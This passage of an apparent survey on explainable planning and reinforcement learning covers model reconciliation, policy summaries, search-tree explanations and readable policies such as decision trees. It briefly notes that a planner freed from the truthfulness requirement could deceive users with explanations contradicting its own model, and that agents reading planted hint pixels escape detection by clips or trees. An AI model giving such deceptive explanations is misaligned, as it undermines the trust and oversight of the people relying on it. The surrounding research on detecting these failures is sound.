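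In the rover setting, the explanation group was slightly ahead early on, but the other group caught up. People who had already used the tool in another setting seemed to gain more from the explanations, though this difference was not significant either. Participants rated the helpfulness of the explanations at about 6 out of 7 in all three settings, even though the explanations had made little difference to the rover plans.

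*Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) used a harder version of the parent's afternoon, with 19 goals and 224 minimal conflicts, and let people ask "what if" and "how" as well as "why not". To answer "how", the program computes minimal correction sets, which are the smallest sets of goals whose removal makes the rest achievable. If a parent can't both cook dinner and take the children to their match, the answer to "how can I find time to cook dinner?" is to cancel the match.

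All 131 participants had access to these answers, 65 through fixed question forms and 66 through a language model that translated between ordinary sentences and the planner's formulas. After 15 minutes, participants' best scores averaged 20.5 out of a possible 27 with the forms and 20.8 with the language model, which was not a significant difference. Only 19 of the 131 found the best combination, even though they could all get exact answers to all these questions. The study had no group without explanations, so it can't show how much the answers helped.

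In the 2022 study, 14% of the people without access to explanations suggested questions about how the task itself worked, such as whether one truck could leave a package somewhere for another to pick up. A list of conflicts is of little use to someone who doesn't know what the trucks can do.

### Correcting the user's beliefs

Chakraborti and colleagues criticise earlier planning systems for explaining a plan only in terms of the planner's own model, a practice they call a soliloquy. In their view, a plan needs explaining when it is the best one in the planner's model but not in the user's, and the explanation should correct the user's model.

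Let $M^R$ be the planner's model (the R stands for robot) and $M^H$ the user's. Each contains an initial state, a goal, and the conditions, effects and costs of the actions. $C(\pi, M)$ is the cost of plan $\pi$ in model $M$, and $C^*_M$ is the cost of the cheapest plan in that model. The planner's plan $\pi^*$ is optimal in its own model, but the user thinks that a cheaper one exists:

$$C(\pi^*, M^R) = C^*_{M^R}, \qquad C(\pi^*, M^H) > C^*_{M^H}$$

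An explanation is a set of corrections that changes $M^H$ into a new model $\widehat{M}$. Each correction must agree with the planner's model. The explanation is complete if the plan is optimal in the corrected model:

$$C(\pi^*, \widehat{M}) = C^*_{\widehat{M}}$$

Chakraborti and colleagues look for the smallest complete explanation. They call the whole task model reconciliation.

Suppose a dispatcher believes that the bridge is certainly closed and that the road takes 6 hours. In the planner's model, the bridge has a 0.2 chance of being closed and the road takes 5 hours. In the dispatcher's model, the bridge is worth 10 − 8 − 1 = 1 and the road is worth 10 − 6 = 4, so taking the bridge looks like the wrong choice.

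| Beliefs corrected | Value of the bridge | Value of the road |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Closure chance | 5.8 | 4.0 |
| Road time | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| Both | 5.8 | 5.0 |

Correcting the closure chance is enough to make the bridge the better choice, while correcting only the road time makes the bridge look even worse. The smallest explanation is therefore that the bridge is closed on only one day in five, and it leaves out the road time.

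To find such an explanation, the program starts with the user's model and tries single corrections, then pairs, and so on. After each change, it checks whether the plan is now optimal. Each check can require solving a planning problem, and ten differences between the models give 1,024 possible combinations. On the test problems with ten differences, the search took from about 12 seconds to almost two hours.

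The explanations were often much shorter than the full list of differences. In two of the three test domains, one to three corrections out of ten were enough, but the third, which involved deliveries, took four or five out of five. The "users" in these tests were copies of the planner's model with randomly chosen conditions and effects removed. Real users' misunderstandings may be less scattered, and they may include conditions or effects that aren't in the planner's model.

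A planner can also avoid the need for an explanation by doing what the user expects. If the truck took the road, the dispatcher would have nothing to ask, but the company would lose 0.8 per trip on average. Chakraborti and colleagues mention this option, which others have studied, and note that the expected plan may not always be possible.

Some studies have tested model reconciliation with people. According to *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026), participants in studies that displayed planning problems on maps understood the corrections and considered them necessary. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a book on planning for systems that work with people, also reports that the explanations were useful in many scenarios. These findings are encouraging, but given the rover result, people's opinion of an explanation is weak evidence that it improves their decisions.

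### False beliefs that remain

The smallest explanation can stop working when the user learns something else. Suppose someone expects the Fetch robot to move without tucking in its arm. Telling them that the robot can move only with its arm tucked in is enough to explain the plan. If they later learn that the robot must also lower its torso, but not that tucking in the arm does this, they will expect a separate step for lowering the torso, and the plan will look wrong again.

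Chakraborti and colleagues therefore define a second kind of explanation, the smallest one that no further true correction can undo. For Fetch, the two corrections are that the robot must lower its torso before moving and that tucking in its arm lowers the torso. Such an explanation usually takes longer to find. In one test problem, it contained three corrections instead of two, and the search took 1,101 seconds instead of 19.

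Even this stronger guarantee covers only the plan in question. The dispatcher's single correction meets it, because the bridge would still have a higher value than the road, 5.8 to 5.0, if they later learned the true road time. But until they learn it, they will misjudge the planner's choice on some other days. The planner switches to the road when the chance of a closure rises above one third, while the dispatcher, who still values the road at 4.0, expects the switch at one half. If the forecast is 0.4, the planner takes the road and the dispatcher is puzzled again. A dispatcher who works with the planner every day would be better off learning both facts at the start, although the shorter explanation is fine for someone who asks only once.

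The requirement that corrections be true also matters. If the program falsely told the dispatcher that the road took 10 hours, the road would be worth 0 and the bridge 1, and the plan would look optimal after one correction. Chakraborti and colleagues acknowledge that without this requirement, a planner could deceive people with explanations that contradict its own model.

### Guessing what the user believes

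All of this assumes that the program has an accurate model of what the user believes. Chakraborti and colleagues take the user's model as given, and say that in practice the system would have to learn it. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) states that the "user's model" is only the agent's estimate of what the user has in mind.

A wrong guess about the dispatcher's beliefs can do harm. Suppose the program assumes that the dispatcher knows the true closure chance but thinks the road takes 4 hours. In that model the road is worth 6.0 and the bridge 5.8, so the smallest explanation is that the road really takes 5 hours. The actual dispatcher believes that the bridge is closed and had expected the road to take 6 hours, so this explanation gives them one more reason to prefer the road. It is true and correctly computed, but it doesn't address their belief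 about the bridge.

An empirical follow-up, *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2018), notes that people's models are hard to obtain, especially for whole tasks, and that an explanation should also suit people's reasoning abilities and preferences. The original method assumes that users can find the best plan in their own model as well as the planner can, but someone with no false beliefs may still not see why a plan is good. The assumption is plausible for two routes, but not for the parent's afternoon with 19 goals, where few people found the best combination even with the planner's help.

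Krarup and colleagues avoid guessing by letting the user choose the questions, but the user then has to diagnose the disagreement. A comparison of the two routes would show the dispatcher that the planner expects 3.2 hours for the bridge and 5 for the road, but the dispatcher would have to work out that the first figure depends on how often the bridge closes. A practical system could start with the comparison and then ask what surprised the dispatcher, because the answer would give some evidence of what they believe.

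### When the planner's model is wrong

The person who writes the planner's model can also make mistakes, and every explanation in this section is correct only with respect to that model. If the bridge has started to close on half of all days and nobody has updated the planner, model reconciliation will replace the dispatcher's correct belief with the outdated figure of 0.2. Similarly, a planner explaining a goal conflict can prove that the fuel isn't enough for three packages and still be wrong because its model leaves out a filling station.

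Restricting the model can't fill such a gap, because any plan this forces must already be possible in the original model. If the farm track is missing from the model, asking about the road will never produce a plan that uses the track, though the dispatcher might notice its absence.

Explanations can therefore help people check a model, provided that they are free to reject what they are told. Krarup and colleagues describe a case in which engineers introduced planning software to control drilling. During development, the users mostly asked about the model as a whole, to check that it was correct. Once they trusted it, they asked about particular actions and their alternatives. Chakraborti and colleagues also allow for a user who disputes a correction and gets the planner's model changed instead.

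An agent that has learned its policy often has no such model to inspect. Baier and colleagues see no reason in principle why model reconciliation shouldn't work in reinforcement learning, but they found very little research on it. One difficulty is that an agent like the truck's has no separate estimate of the chance of closure that a program could compare with the dispatcher's.

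## Showing how the agent behaves and what it expects

The explanations so far have answered questions about one decision or one plan. A dispatcher who will work with the truck's agent for months also needs a mental model, an idea of how the agent works that lets them predict what it will do in new situations. Some researchers think people form such a model best by watching the agent, as someone might learn a driver's habits by riding along for a week. The difficulty is choosing what to show, which can be the agent's behaviour in a few situations or the futures it expects when it makes a choice.

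### Picking the moments that matter

Most of a truck's day is open road, so a plain recording wastes the viewer's time. A policy summary is a short selection of situations that shows how an agent behaves overall. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, select these situations by importance, which they define as the gap between the best and the worst Q-value in a state:

$$I(s) = \max_{a} Q(s,a) - \min_{a} Q(s,a)$$

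At the truck's depot, the importance is 5.8 − 5.0 = 0.8. It would be about 4 at a junction where the wrong turn adds four hours, and 0 at one where both turns lead to the customer equally fast.

The program runs the agent in a simulator and keeps a fixed number of clips, five in the experiments. When the agent reaches a state more important than the least important one in the collection, the program replaces that state's clip with a clip of the new one. Each clip has 40 consecutive states, including ten after the important one, because a single frame would mean little to a viewer. The program then skips the next 50 states so that clips don't overlap.

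The five most important moments may still look alike. For example, they may all be narrow escapes from the same ghost. A variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, therefore compares each new state only with the most similar one in the summary and replaces that one if the new state is more important. This way, a less important clip can stay in the summary if it shows something different.

Amir and Amir tested both versions on three Ms. Pac-Man agents, which had trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games and scored 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points on average. In the first experiment, 40 people watched summaries of two agents at a time, without the scores, and chose one to play on their behalf, earning 10 cents for each correct choice. The odds of a correct choice were about 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with clips from the start of play, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. The advantage over random clips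 was significant only for the comparison between the second-best and the best agent. Clips from the start of play did worst in the comparison between the weakest and the best agent, which should have been the easiest. The best agent seems to have taken more risks early on, and people thought it was about to lose.

A second experiment, with 48 people, added HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. When participants compared the two weaker agents, which were the hardest to tell apart, their odds of choosing correctly were 4.2 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV as with the basic version. Participants often mentioned a clip in which the weakest agent got eaten. In the other two comparisons, the versions did not differ significantly.

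The questions in these experiments had right answers, so the results are better evidence than ratings of how helpful a summary seems, though people mostly preferred HIGHLIGHTS on that measure too. But picking the better player is easier than predicting what it will do, and Amir and Amir left prediction for later work. People's confidence was also a poor guide to their accuracy. In the comparison where HIGHLIGHTS clearly improved accuracy over random clips, it did not make people more confident. Amir and Amir suggest that viewers of a short summary don't know what it left out.

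### What the clips leave out

HIGHLIGHTS measures importance using the agent's own Q-values, which can be wrong. The truck's agent that trained only in summer values the bridge at 7 and the road at 5 every morning, so the depot always has an importance of 2.0. On a morning when the bridge is certain to be closed, it is really worth 1, and the true gap is 4.0. A dispatcher would most want to see that morning, but HIGHLIGHTS ranks it no higher than a sunny one.

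The worst action can also inflate a state's importance. If the truck could also refuse the job, for a return of 0, the importance of the depot would rise to 5.8 and would stay at 5 or more even if the two routes were equally good. Amir and Amir acknowledge both problems and suggest, among other remedies, combining the values of several agents.

A rare failure may not appear in simulated runs. If the agent does something disastrous on one run in a thousand, 50 simulated runs have about a 5% chance of including it. But showing the failure can also mislead people, since a viewer who sees one crash in five clips may think that the agent crashes often. For this reason, Amir and Amir want summaries to convey how likely each situation is.

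Clips also show what the agent does but not why. The Atari agents that read the planted hint pixels looked just like the control agents when they played, so better-chosen clips would probably not have exposed them. A dispatcher who sees the truck take the bridge on Monday and the road on Tuesday has to guess whether the forecast, the traffic or the load caused the change. Baier and colleagues complain that summaries of whole policies are often too high-level to be helpful.

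The selection is easier when the purpose is more specific. *I Don't Think So* (2021) summarises the disagreements between two agents, which helps someone choose between them. ASQ-IT lets users describe how a situation starts and ends, and plays back matching clips. For example, a user can ask for clips in which a car starts behind another car in lane 1 and ends in lane 4. The dispatcher could use it to ask for mornings with a closure notice, if any of the recordings contain one.

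### Teaching with chosen examples

Someone who wants to teach a policy can choose examples for what a learner will infer from them. Researchers usually assume that people reason backwards from the agent's behaviour to its rewards, which is called inverse reinforcement learning, and then use those rewards to predict what it will do elsewhere. Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, sets out the mathematics. The reward is a weighted sum of features, with weights $w$, and $\mu$ is the expected total of each feature along a route. If the agent takes the best route, then for every other route

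$$w^{\top}\left(\mu_{\text{shown}} - \mu_{\text{other}}\right) \geq 0$$

Suppose the dispatcher knows that an hour costs 1 and wants to find the cost $c$ of a unit of damage. The bridge takes 3.2 hours on average and does one unit of damage, while the road takes 5 hours and does none. If the truck takes the bridge, the dispatcher can infer that $3.2 + c \leq 5$, so $c$ is at most 1.8. On a morning when the chance of a closure is 0.4, the bridge takes 4.4 hours on average and the truck takes the road, so $4.4 + c \geq 5$ and $c$ is at least 0.6. These two trips narrow $c$ to between 0.6 and 1.8, and its true value is 1. More trips over the bridge in good weather would not narrow the range further.

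According to Narayan, earlier studies found that people predict a robot better if the examples gradually get harder and if they receive feedback on test questions, but that their understanding of subtle policies seems to stop improving at some point. Narayan's thesis tries a technique from mathematics teaching, where pupils study a wrong solution and correct it. Participants learned the policies of two robots in small grid worlds. One group predicted the robot's route in new situations, a second group also explained their predictions, and a third saw a wrong route, explained the mistake and gave the right route. Most of the wrong routes came from common errors in an earlier study, such as cutting through mud when going round was better.

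The results supported none of Narayan's six hypotheses. Of 39 participants, 30 came back for a second test a day or so later. The two groups that had written explanations did slightly better than on the first test and the control group did slightly worse, but these differences were far from significant. Five of the 13 people in the second group had dropped out, which could have changed its average. The abstract says the findings suggest better retention, but these numbers are too weak to support that. Narayan estimates that a proper test would need 20 to 40 people per group.

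The written explanations were more informative. Of the 25 people who wrote them, 15 reasoned mainly about costs and rewards, and they did better than most of the others. The other ten mostly did something else, such as copying an earlier demonstration. So the assumption behind the choice of examples is reasonable for many learners.

### Displaying the search tree

When an agent plans by searching, its search tree records the futures it considered. *Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations* (2021) argues that explanations of a purely reactive network can reveal little more than that a decision was bad, while a search breaks the decision into steps people can check. It found no earlier systematic study of search trees as explanations.

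*Beyond Value* (2022) describes such a display for a strategy game in which two sides buy buildings in a top and a bottom lane. Each box in the tree is a state, and each branch from it is a pair of actions, one for the agent and one for its opponent. The branch leads to the state the agent predicts for 30 seconds later, with each side's chances of winning in each lane. In one branch, the agent buys three buildings for the bottom lane, its opponent buys one for the top lane, and the agent predicts a 95.4% chance of winning through the top lane. A viewer who finds this overconfident can point to the exact prediction that looks wrong.

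The number of possible futures makes a search hard to explain. A truck that chooses among three roads at each of ten junctions has 59,049 possible routes, even before accounting for closures. Monte Carlo tree search examines only some of them, returning often to promising branches and barely trying the rest. Lu, Bahavarnia and colleagues (2026) note in *Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search* that a user may see only the chosen action or a list of visit counts and average values, which don't directly explain why the search rejected an alternative. Simon Lucas similarly said, at the seminar that Baier and colleagues report on, that the simulated futures already explain something, but users need more help to see how a particular action leads to a particular outcome.

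### Asking the tree a question

A program can read the tree and answer questions about it. An, Baier and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling MCTS Explainability for Sequential Planning Through Computation Tree Logic*, do this for a service that assigns passengers to minibuses. Computation tree logic is a formal language for statements about branching futures. Its operators come in pairs. The first letter is A for "in every branch" or E for "in at least one branch", and the second can be G for "at every point from now on" or F for "at some point". For the truck's bridge route,

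$$EF(\text{bridge closed}), \qquad AG(\text{travel time} \leq 5)$$

The first statement is true, because the tree contains a future with a closure. The second is false, because that future takes 8 hours.

In the minibus system, users fill in a question template, such as whether a certain passenger will arrive late. The program turns the question into a formula, checks it against the search tree and puts the result into a prepared text. In one example, based on about 150 simulated futures, the program answered that the passenger would miss the requested time by 19 to 27 minutes in about 10% of cases, because the vehicle would make about four other stops first. If the user asks why the system didn't choose another vehicle, the program first checks whether that vehicle would break a fixed rule, such as a capacity limit, and then compares the delays. If the search hardly tried an option, the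 program resumes the search from that branch so that the answer doesn't depend on a handful of simulations.

The percentages may mislead because An and colleagues calculate them from violations across the expanded nodes of the tree. The truck's bridge route has two outcomes, open and closed, so half of its outcome nodes are late, although the chance of a closure is only 0.2. Unless the program weights the nodes by how often the search visited them, a dispatcher could badly misjudge the risk. In a survey, 82 people rated the text answers above both a map and a display of the tree, but ratings wouldn't reveal this kind of error.

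Somebody also has to write the templates and formulas for every new task. In *Combining LLMs with Logic-Based Framework to Explain MCTS*, An, Wang and colleagues (2025) let people ask questions in their own words and use a language model to translate them into logic, but they still rely on 26 predefined types of question about decisions. Lu and colleagues drop the logic and have a language model answer directly from the recorded tree. When they tried it on 21 questions about a robot crossing a slippery frozen lake, 15 of the answers mentioned all the evidence they were looking for. They checked only that the evidence was mentioned, and their printed example answer gives the risk of moving down as 34.1% in one paragraph and 78.4% in the next.

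### When the agent expects its rewards

An agent without a search tree still has expectations, but its Q-value squeezes them into one number. Reward decomposition splits this number by kind of reward. Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, split it by time instead. Their network gives a list of the rewards it expects at each of the next $N$ steps, followed by one number for everything later:

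$$\left(\mathbb{E}[R_t],\ \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[R_{t+1}],\ \ldots,\ \gamma^{N-1}\mathbb{E}[R_{t+N-1}],\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i \geq N} \gamma^{i} R_{t+i}\Big]\right)$$

The entries add up to the ordinary Q-value. In their example, a drone can fly down past four coins worth 1 point each or up to a treasure worth 4. With a discount factor of 0.95, the Q-values are 3.52 and 3.26, which look much alike. The lists do not:

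| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.26 |

Both routes bring 4 points before discounting, and the drone prefers the coins because they come sooner.

Towers and colleagues train the network by comparing each entry in one state's list with the preceding entry in the next state's list, since a reward expected in five steps should be four steps away after the next move. They retrained existing agents for three Atari games. Training ran about 10% slower, and the new agents scored at least as well as the old ones in the runs whose final scores they list. In Space Invaders, the agent expected a reward every eight or nine steps, and its predictions had sharp peaks for the next two rewards but were blurred for later ones. In Seaquest, firing brought a reward a little sooner than waiting, but after that the two lists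 were the same. The Q-values alone would not have explained why the choice made almost no difference in the long run.

In the truck example, reward decomposition gave 10 for the delivery on either route, so the difference was 0. When the delivery reward is split by time, without discounting, the bridge has an expected reward of 8 at hour 2 and 2 at hour 8, while the road has 10 at hour 5. A dispatcher who knows that a delivery always earns 10 can read the bridge's numbers as an 80% chance of arriving at hour 2 and a 20% chance of arriving at hour 8, but wouldn't learn that a closure causes the delay. For the agent that trained only in summer, the bridge's whole 10 would appear at hour 2, and the dispatcher would see that this agent doesn't expect delays. Towers and colleagues aim the method at developers and did not test it with users.

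### Patterns across many runs

A single decision or forecast does not reveal some of an agent's habits. In *TREX*, Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic (2026) look for the habits that let an agent balance several objectives, such as speed and energy use. They record the agent at a given balance between these objectives, cut the recordings into overlapping segments of 20 steps and group similar segments automatically. Then they train a smaller agent on all the recordings, and other agents on the recordings with one group left out each time. If leaving out a group makes an agent faster but increases its energy use, the movements in that group probably helped to save energy.

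They tried this on three simulated robots. One was HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, here with equal weight on both objectives (higher numbers are better):

| Group left out | Speed | Energy saving |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,781 | 2,129 |
| Group 0 | 2,387 | 1,813 |
| Group 1 | 2,206 | 2,004 |
| Group 2 | 1,273 | 2,360 |

Videos of typical segments showed short, slow hops in group 0 and longer, faster strides in the other two. This fits the numbers for groups 0 and 2, but leaving out group 1 also made the robot faster, which is odd if group 1 consists of fast strides. The paper's discussion also states the result for group 0 backwards. It is somewhat unclear which agent the numbers describe, since the smaller agent trained on all the recordings was about 10% slower than the original. When speed had three times the weight of energy, leaving out any one group had little effect. The method does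 test each pattern by removing it, unlike a HIGHLIGHTS summary, but it needs a new agent for every group.

Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *BXRL*, let the user choose which behaviour to explain. Their example is a music service that plays the same song in response to 10% of all requests. Each choice is harmless on its own, so explaining one wouldn't reveal the problem. They define a behaviour as any function that turns a policy into a number, $m: \Pi \to \mathbb{R}$, where a higher number means the policy shows the behaviour more strongly. For the truck, $m$ could be the average probability of taking the bridge over a fixed set of mornings when the chance of a closure is above one third. It would be 0 for an agent with correct values and 1 for the one that trained in summer. Because the user supplies the mornings, it doesn't matter how rare they are, but somebody has to suspect the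 problem first.

Rachum and colleagues demonstrate such a measure in a driving simulator, using six hand-picked situations in which the agent's choice led to a crash two steps later. The agent first learned to survive by slowing down and keeping right. Later it learned to speed up and crashed more often, because the reward for speed outweighed the occasional penalty. That explanation comes from the rewards, since Rachum and colleagues did not build a method that explains $m$. They describe how to adapt three existing methods. The first would trace a behaviour to training experiences, the second would attribute it to input features using Shapley values, and the third would find the smallest change to the policy that would reduce it.

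A behaviour can also be hard to define with a formula. Rachum and colleagues point out that one car may pull out to overtake 20 metres behind the vehicle in front and another at 10 metres. A measure based on how the first car overtakes could give the second a low score, although anyone watching would say both cars were overtaking.

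## Policies written as trees, rules or programs

Clips, forecasts and saliency maps explain a policy without changing it. The policy is usually a neural network that nobody can read, and the explanation can misdescribe how it makes decisions. Some researchers avoid this risk by writing the policy in a form people can read. The truck's policy can be written in one sentence: take the bridge if the chance of a closure is below one third, and the road otherwise.

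A decision tree expresses this policy with three nodes, one that tests the forecast and two that give the actions. The agent that trained only in summer would have a tree with a single node, "take the bridge", and a dispatcher could see immediately that the agent ignores closures. Saulières counts 88 works that produce readable policies, more than for any other way of explaining a policy.

### Copying a network into a tree

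Trees are hard to train by trial and error. In cart-pole, a standard test in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, an older method that retrains a tree at every step scored only 104 out of 200 after 200,000 runs. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, therefore train a network first and then fit a tree to its decisions. Their algorithm, VIPER, has four steps:

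1. Run the network and record the states it visits, with the action it takes in each.
2. Draw a sample from these records in which states where a mistake is costly appear more often.
3. Fit a decision tree to the sample with a standard algorithm.
4. Run the tree, look up what the network would do in each state the tree reaches, add these examples to the records, and return to step 2.

After a set number of rounds, VIPER keeps the best tree. Step 4 matters because the tree makes mistakes that the network doesn't. If the tree takes a wrong turn, the truck may end up on a street the network never used, and the original records contain no example of how to get back.

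The weight in step 2 is essentially the gap between the best and worst Q-values that HIGHLIGHTS uses to choose its clips. For the truck, it is 4.0 on a morning when the bridge is certain to be closed. When the chance of a closure is 0.3, the two routes are worth 5.2 and 5, so the weight is 0.2. The morning with the certain closure is therefore 20 times as likely to enter the sample. A tree that puts the threshold at 0.35 instead of one third will sometimes disagree with the network, but each disagreement loses at most 0.1.

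Bastani and colleagues also construct a small problem in which a policy's agreement with the network is a poor measure of how well it performs. One policy copies the network in every state but one and earns nothing, while another disagrees almost everywhere and earns nearly the maximum. They prove a limit on how much reward a copy trained with these weights can lose, but the proof doesn't cover decision trees, so VIPER has no such guarantee.

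The method worked well on small problems. A tree with three nodes got a perfect score on cart-pole. In Pong, 31 nodes were enough to break even with the built-in opponent, a tree with 127 scored 20 out of 21, and a perfect score took 769. The older copying method, which does not account for how serious each mistake is, needed 7,967 nodes for the same result.

### A tree that plays and a tree that imitates

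Bastani and colleagues mainly wanted policies that a computer could check. For a simplified Pong with a wall in place of the opponent, VIPER produced a 31-node tree that played 50 games perfectly. They then had a solver search all the permitted starting positions for one from which the tree would lose. It found one in which the ball starts near the edge of the screen, and the paddle moves back and forth and may miss. They corrected this by adding one node to the top of the tree, and the solver proved that the new tree never loses.

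The network did not lose from that starting position. If the tree plays the game, the miss was a fault in the policy, which the researchers could find and repair. If the network plays and the tree is used to explain it, the explanation was wrong, and someone who relied on it would have expected the network to miss.

A tree can also hide what a network responds to. In the full version of Pong, the network received images, while the tree received numbers such as the ball's position and speed. A tree built this way could not have exposed the agents that read planted hint pixels, because the hints would not have been among its features. It would probably have shown a plausible rule about the ball.

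The argument that a readable policy can't give a false account of an agent's decisions applies only when that policy makes the decisions. Saulières classifies 54 works as learning a readable policy directly and 34 as imitating an opaque one. VIPER is in the second group because it trains a decision tree to imitate a neural network, although an engineer can then discard the network and use the tree to make the decisions.

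### Searching for a short program

Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, write policies in a small programming language. Its programs can read a sensor, add up recent readings, do arithmetic and choose between cases. The number of possible programs is enormous, so a person supplies a sketch, a template that restricts their form. For a simulated racing car, the sketch allows programs that switch between PID controllers, standard engineering devices that respond to the current error, the sum of recent errors and how fast the error is changing.

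The search starts by training a network to drive. It then looks for a program that imitates the network, tries similar programs, favoring short ones, and tunes their numbers. The car drives a lap with the best candidate, and the network supplies the action it would have taken at each point, much as in VIPER. The search stops when the reward no longer improves. Without either the sketch or these extra laps, the search ran for twelve hours and found no program that could finish a lap.

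One resulting program controls acceleration using two of the car's 29 sensors. It aims for an engine speed of 0.44 if the car is almost exactly in the middle of the track, and 0.40 otherwise. This rule is easy to follow, but the programs drove more slowly than the network. On the easier of two tracks, a lap took 61.6 seconds with the programs and 54.3 with the network. On the harder one, the programs took 158.9 seconds, 45% longer than the network's 109.7.

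In return, the programs seemed to generalise better. They finished all four tracks not used in training, while the network crashed on every one. Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, suspected that the programs succeeded because they drove slowly. They trained new networks with the reward for speed halved. Only 13 of 30 networks learned to finish a lap on the easier track, and 4 of 15 on the harder one. But about 70% of the 13 also finished each new track, as did all 4 trained on the harder track. On the harder track, these networks were still faster than the program, at 2:24 a lap against 2:38. This is good evidence that much of the programs' advantage came from caution, though the programs were also more reliable to train.

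Rajabpour and colleagues do report one task where a program clearly outperformed the networks. In a maze with few walls, a search that used a language model to write programs found breadth-first search, a textbook algorithm that works on mazes of any size, while the networks failed almost completely. However, the comparison favors the program because the algorithm assumes the agent can jump between distant cells.

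### Rules, regions and safety restrictions

Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, learn logical rules from recordings of an agent. Inductive logic programming searches for the shortest set of rules that reproduces a list of examples, using a vocabulary that a person supplies. In one task, two agents carry requested shelves around a warehouse. A typical rule is that an agent moves forward if it is carrying nothing and a requested shelf is at most one cell to the north.

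The rules imitate the agents poorly in the warehouse. Veronese and colleagues measure how often the rules imply an action when the agent takes it, and this rate rose from about 8% early in training to almost 30% at the end. The rules for loading a shelf did much better than those for moving, perhaps because there are many ways to move to the same place. The measure is also lenient because it doesn't count cases where a rule implies an action that the agent doesn't take, so a rule to go forward in every situation would score 100% for that action.

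Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé (2026), in *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models*, divide the possible states into regions, each containing the states closest to its central point. Each region has a simple controller, a weighted sum of the state's features. They start with one region, fit its controller to the network's actions, and add new regions where the network's Q-values show that the controller is doing badly. Placing new regions at random gave similar scores on the three easier tasks but required about two to three times as many regions.

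*Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) keeps the network as the policy and makes only its safety restrictions readable. A shield is a program that blocks an action if an accident would be too likely even if the agent took the safest available actions afterwards. If the truck's company allowed at most a 30% risk of finding the bridge closed, the shield would stop the truck from taking the bridge on a morning when the chance of a closure was 32%, although the bridge would still be worth slightly more than the road.

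Shields are usually stored as large tables. In a simulation of a three-lane motorway, the table had 232,216 entries, and a single tree that replaced it had 555 nodes. Rieder and colleagues split the tree into smaller ones. The first, with 57 nodes, sorts situations into safe, critical, dangerous and unsafe. A second, with about 45 nodes on average, shows which actions the shield allows in the current kind of situation. The first tree classifies every state correctly, so it represents the shield faithfully. The trees are small partly because people supplied useful features, such as the distance to the nearest car.

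### What readability costs

Researchers who replace the network with a readable policy usually report how much reward the new policy loses. The table also includes results from *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026), which limits its trees to a size of 1,024.

| Task | Source | Size of readable policy | Its score | Network's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | Bastani and colleagues | 3 nodes | 200 | 200 |
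| Pong | Bastani and colleagues | 769 nodes | 21 | 21 |
| Mountain Car | Deproost and colleagues | 6 regions | 90.8 | 93.7 |
| Lunar Lander | Deproost and colleagues | 56 regions | 154.8 | 161.8 |
| Bipedal Walker | Deproost and colleagues | 117 regions | 226.0 | 313.0 |
| HalfCheetah | Bastani and colleagues | 9,757 nodes | 4,014 | 4,189 |
| HalfCheetah | *Decision-tree pruning* | at most 1,024 | 5,023 | 8,898 |

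Trees lose little of their network's score on tasks with few features but much more on the walking and running robots, unless the tree grows far too large for anyone to read. The smaller of the two HalfCheetah trees lost 44% of its network's score and the larger one lost 4%, but they were copied from different networks, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of tree size alone. Sometimes the tree scores higher than the network it copies. In one version of Lunar Lander, *Decision-tree pruning* reports 233 for the tree and 149 for the network, although both scores varied a lot between runs.

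The truck example shows why trees grow large. With a closure chance of $p$, the bridge route takes $2 + 6p$ hours on average and does damage worth 1. If the road's travel time $t$ also varies, the agent should take the bridge whenever $3 + 6p < t$. An ordinary tree tests one feature at a time, so it can only approximate this slanted boundary with a staircase of separate tests on $p$ and $t$, and a closer approximation takes more nodes. A tree that can test weighted sums needs only one test, but Deproost and colleagues note that such tests are harder to read. The problem is worse for robots, whose movements depend on many features at once.

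Part of the performance loss comes from training the tree to copy a neural network. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) finds that VIPER's trees don't achieve the best possible balance of size and performance. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) points out that the copy performs poorly if a tree can't approximate the network well, and its method learns a tree as the policy from the start. Learning the tree directly makes sense because the best small tree may follow a different strategy from the network's. For agents that play better than any human, a simplified policy might also lose the strategies people want to learn from.

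### Whether people understand what they can read

The evidence that people understand these policies is much weaker than the evidence on their scores. Verma and colleagues write that interpretability "cannot be easily demonstrated via experiments", and offer example programs instead. Rieder and colleagues measure interpretability by the number of nodes and leave a user study for later. *Interpretable reinforcement learning for heat pump control through asymmetric differentiable decision trees* (2025) also assumes that a tree with fewer nodes is easier to interpret. *Decision-tree pruning* notes that a larger tree may seem more readable if its features are easier to understand. Saulières mentions a user study by Silva and colleagues that found trees more interpretable than a network, but a tree can be easier to interpret than a network and still be hard to understand.

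Even experts can misread a short rule. Veronese and colleagues say that one of their warehouse rules has the agent load a shelf from the cell directly below it. The rule as printed requires a shelf at distance 0 to the east and 0 to the south, which seems to mean the agent's own cell.

A person can also read a rule correctly without seeing why it works. In Mountain Car, a car in a valley has to reach the top of the hill on its right, but it first has to back up the left slope to gain momentum. One version of Deproost and colleagues' policy has only three regions. In the region where the car starts, the force on it is

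$$F = -1.846x + 39.945v - 1.567$$

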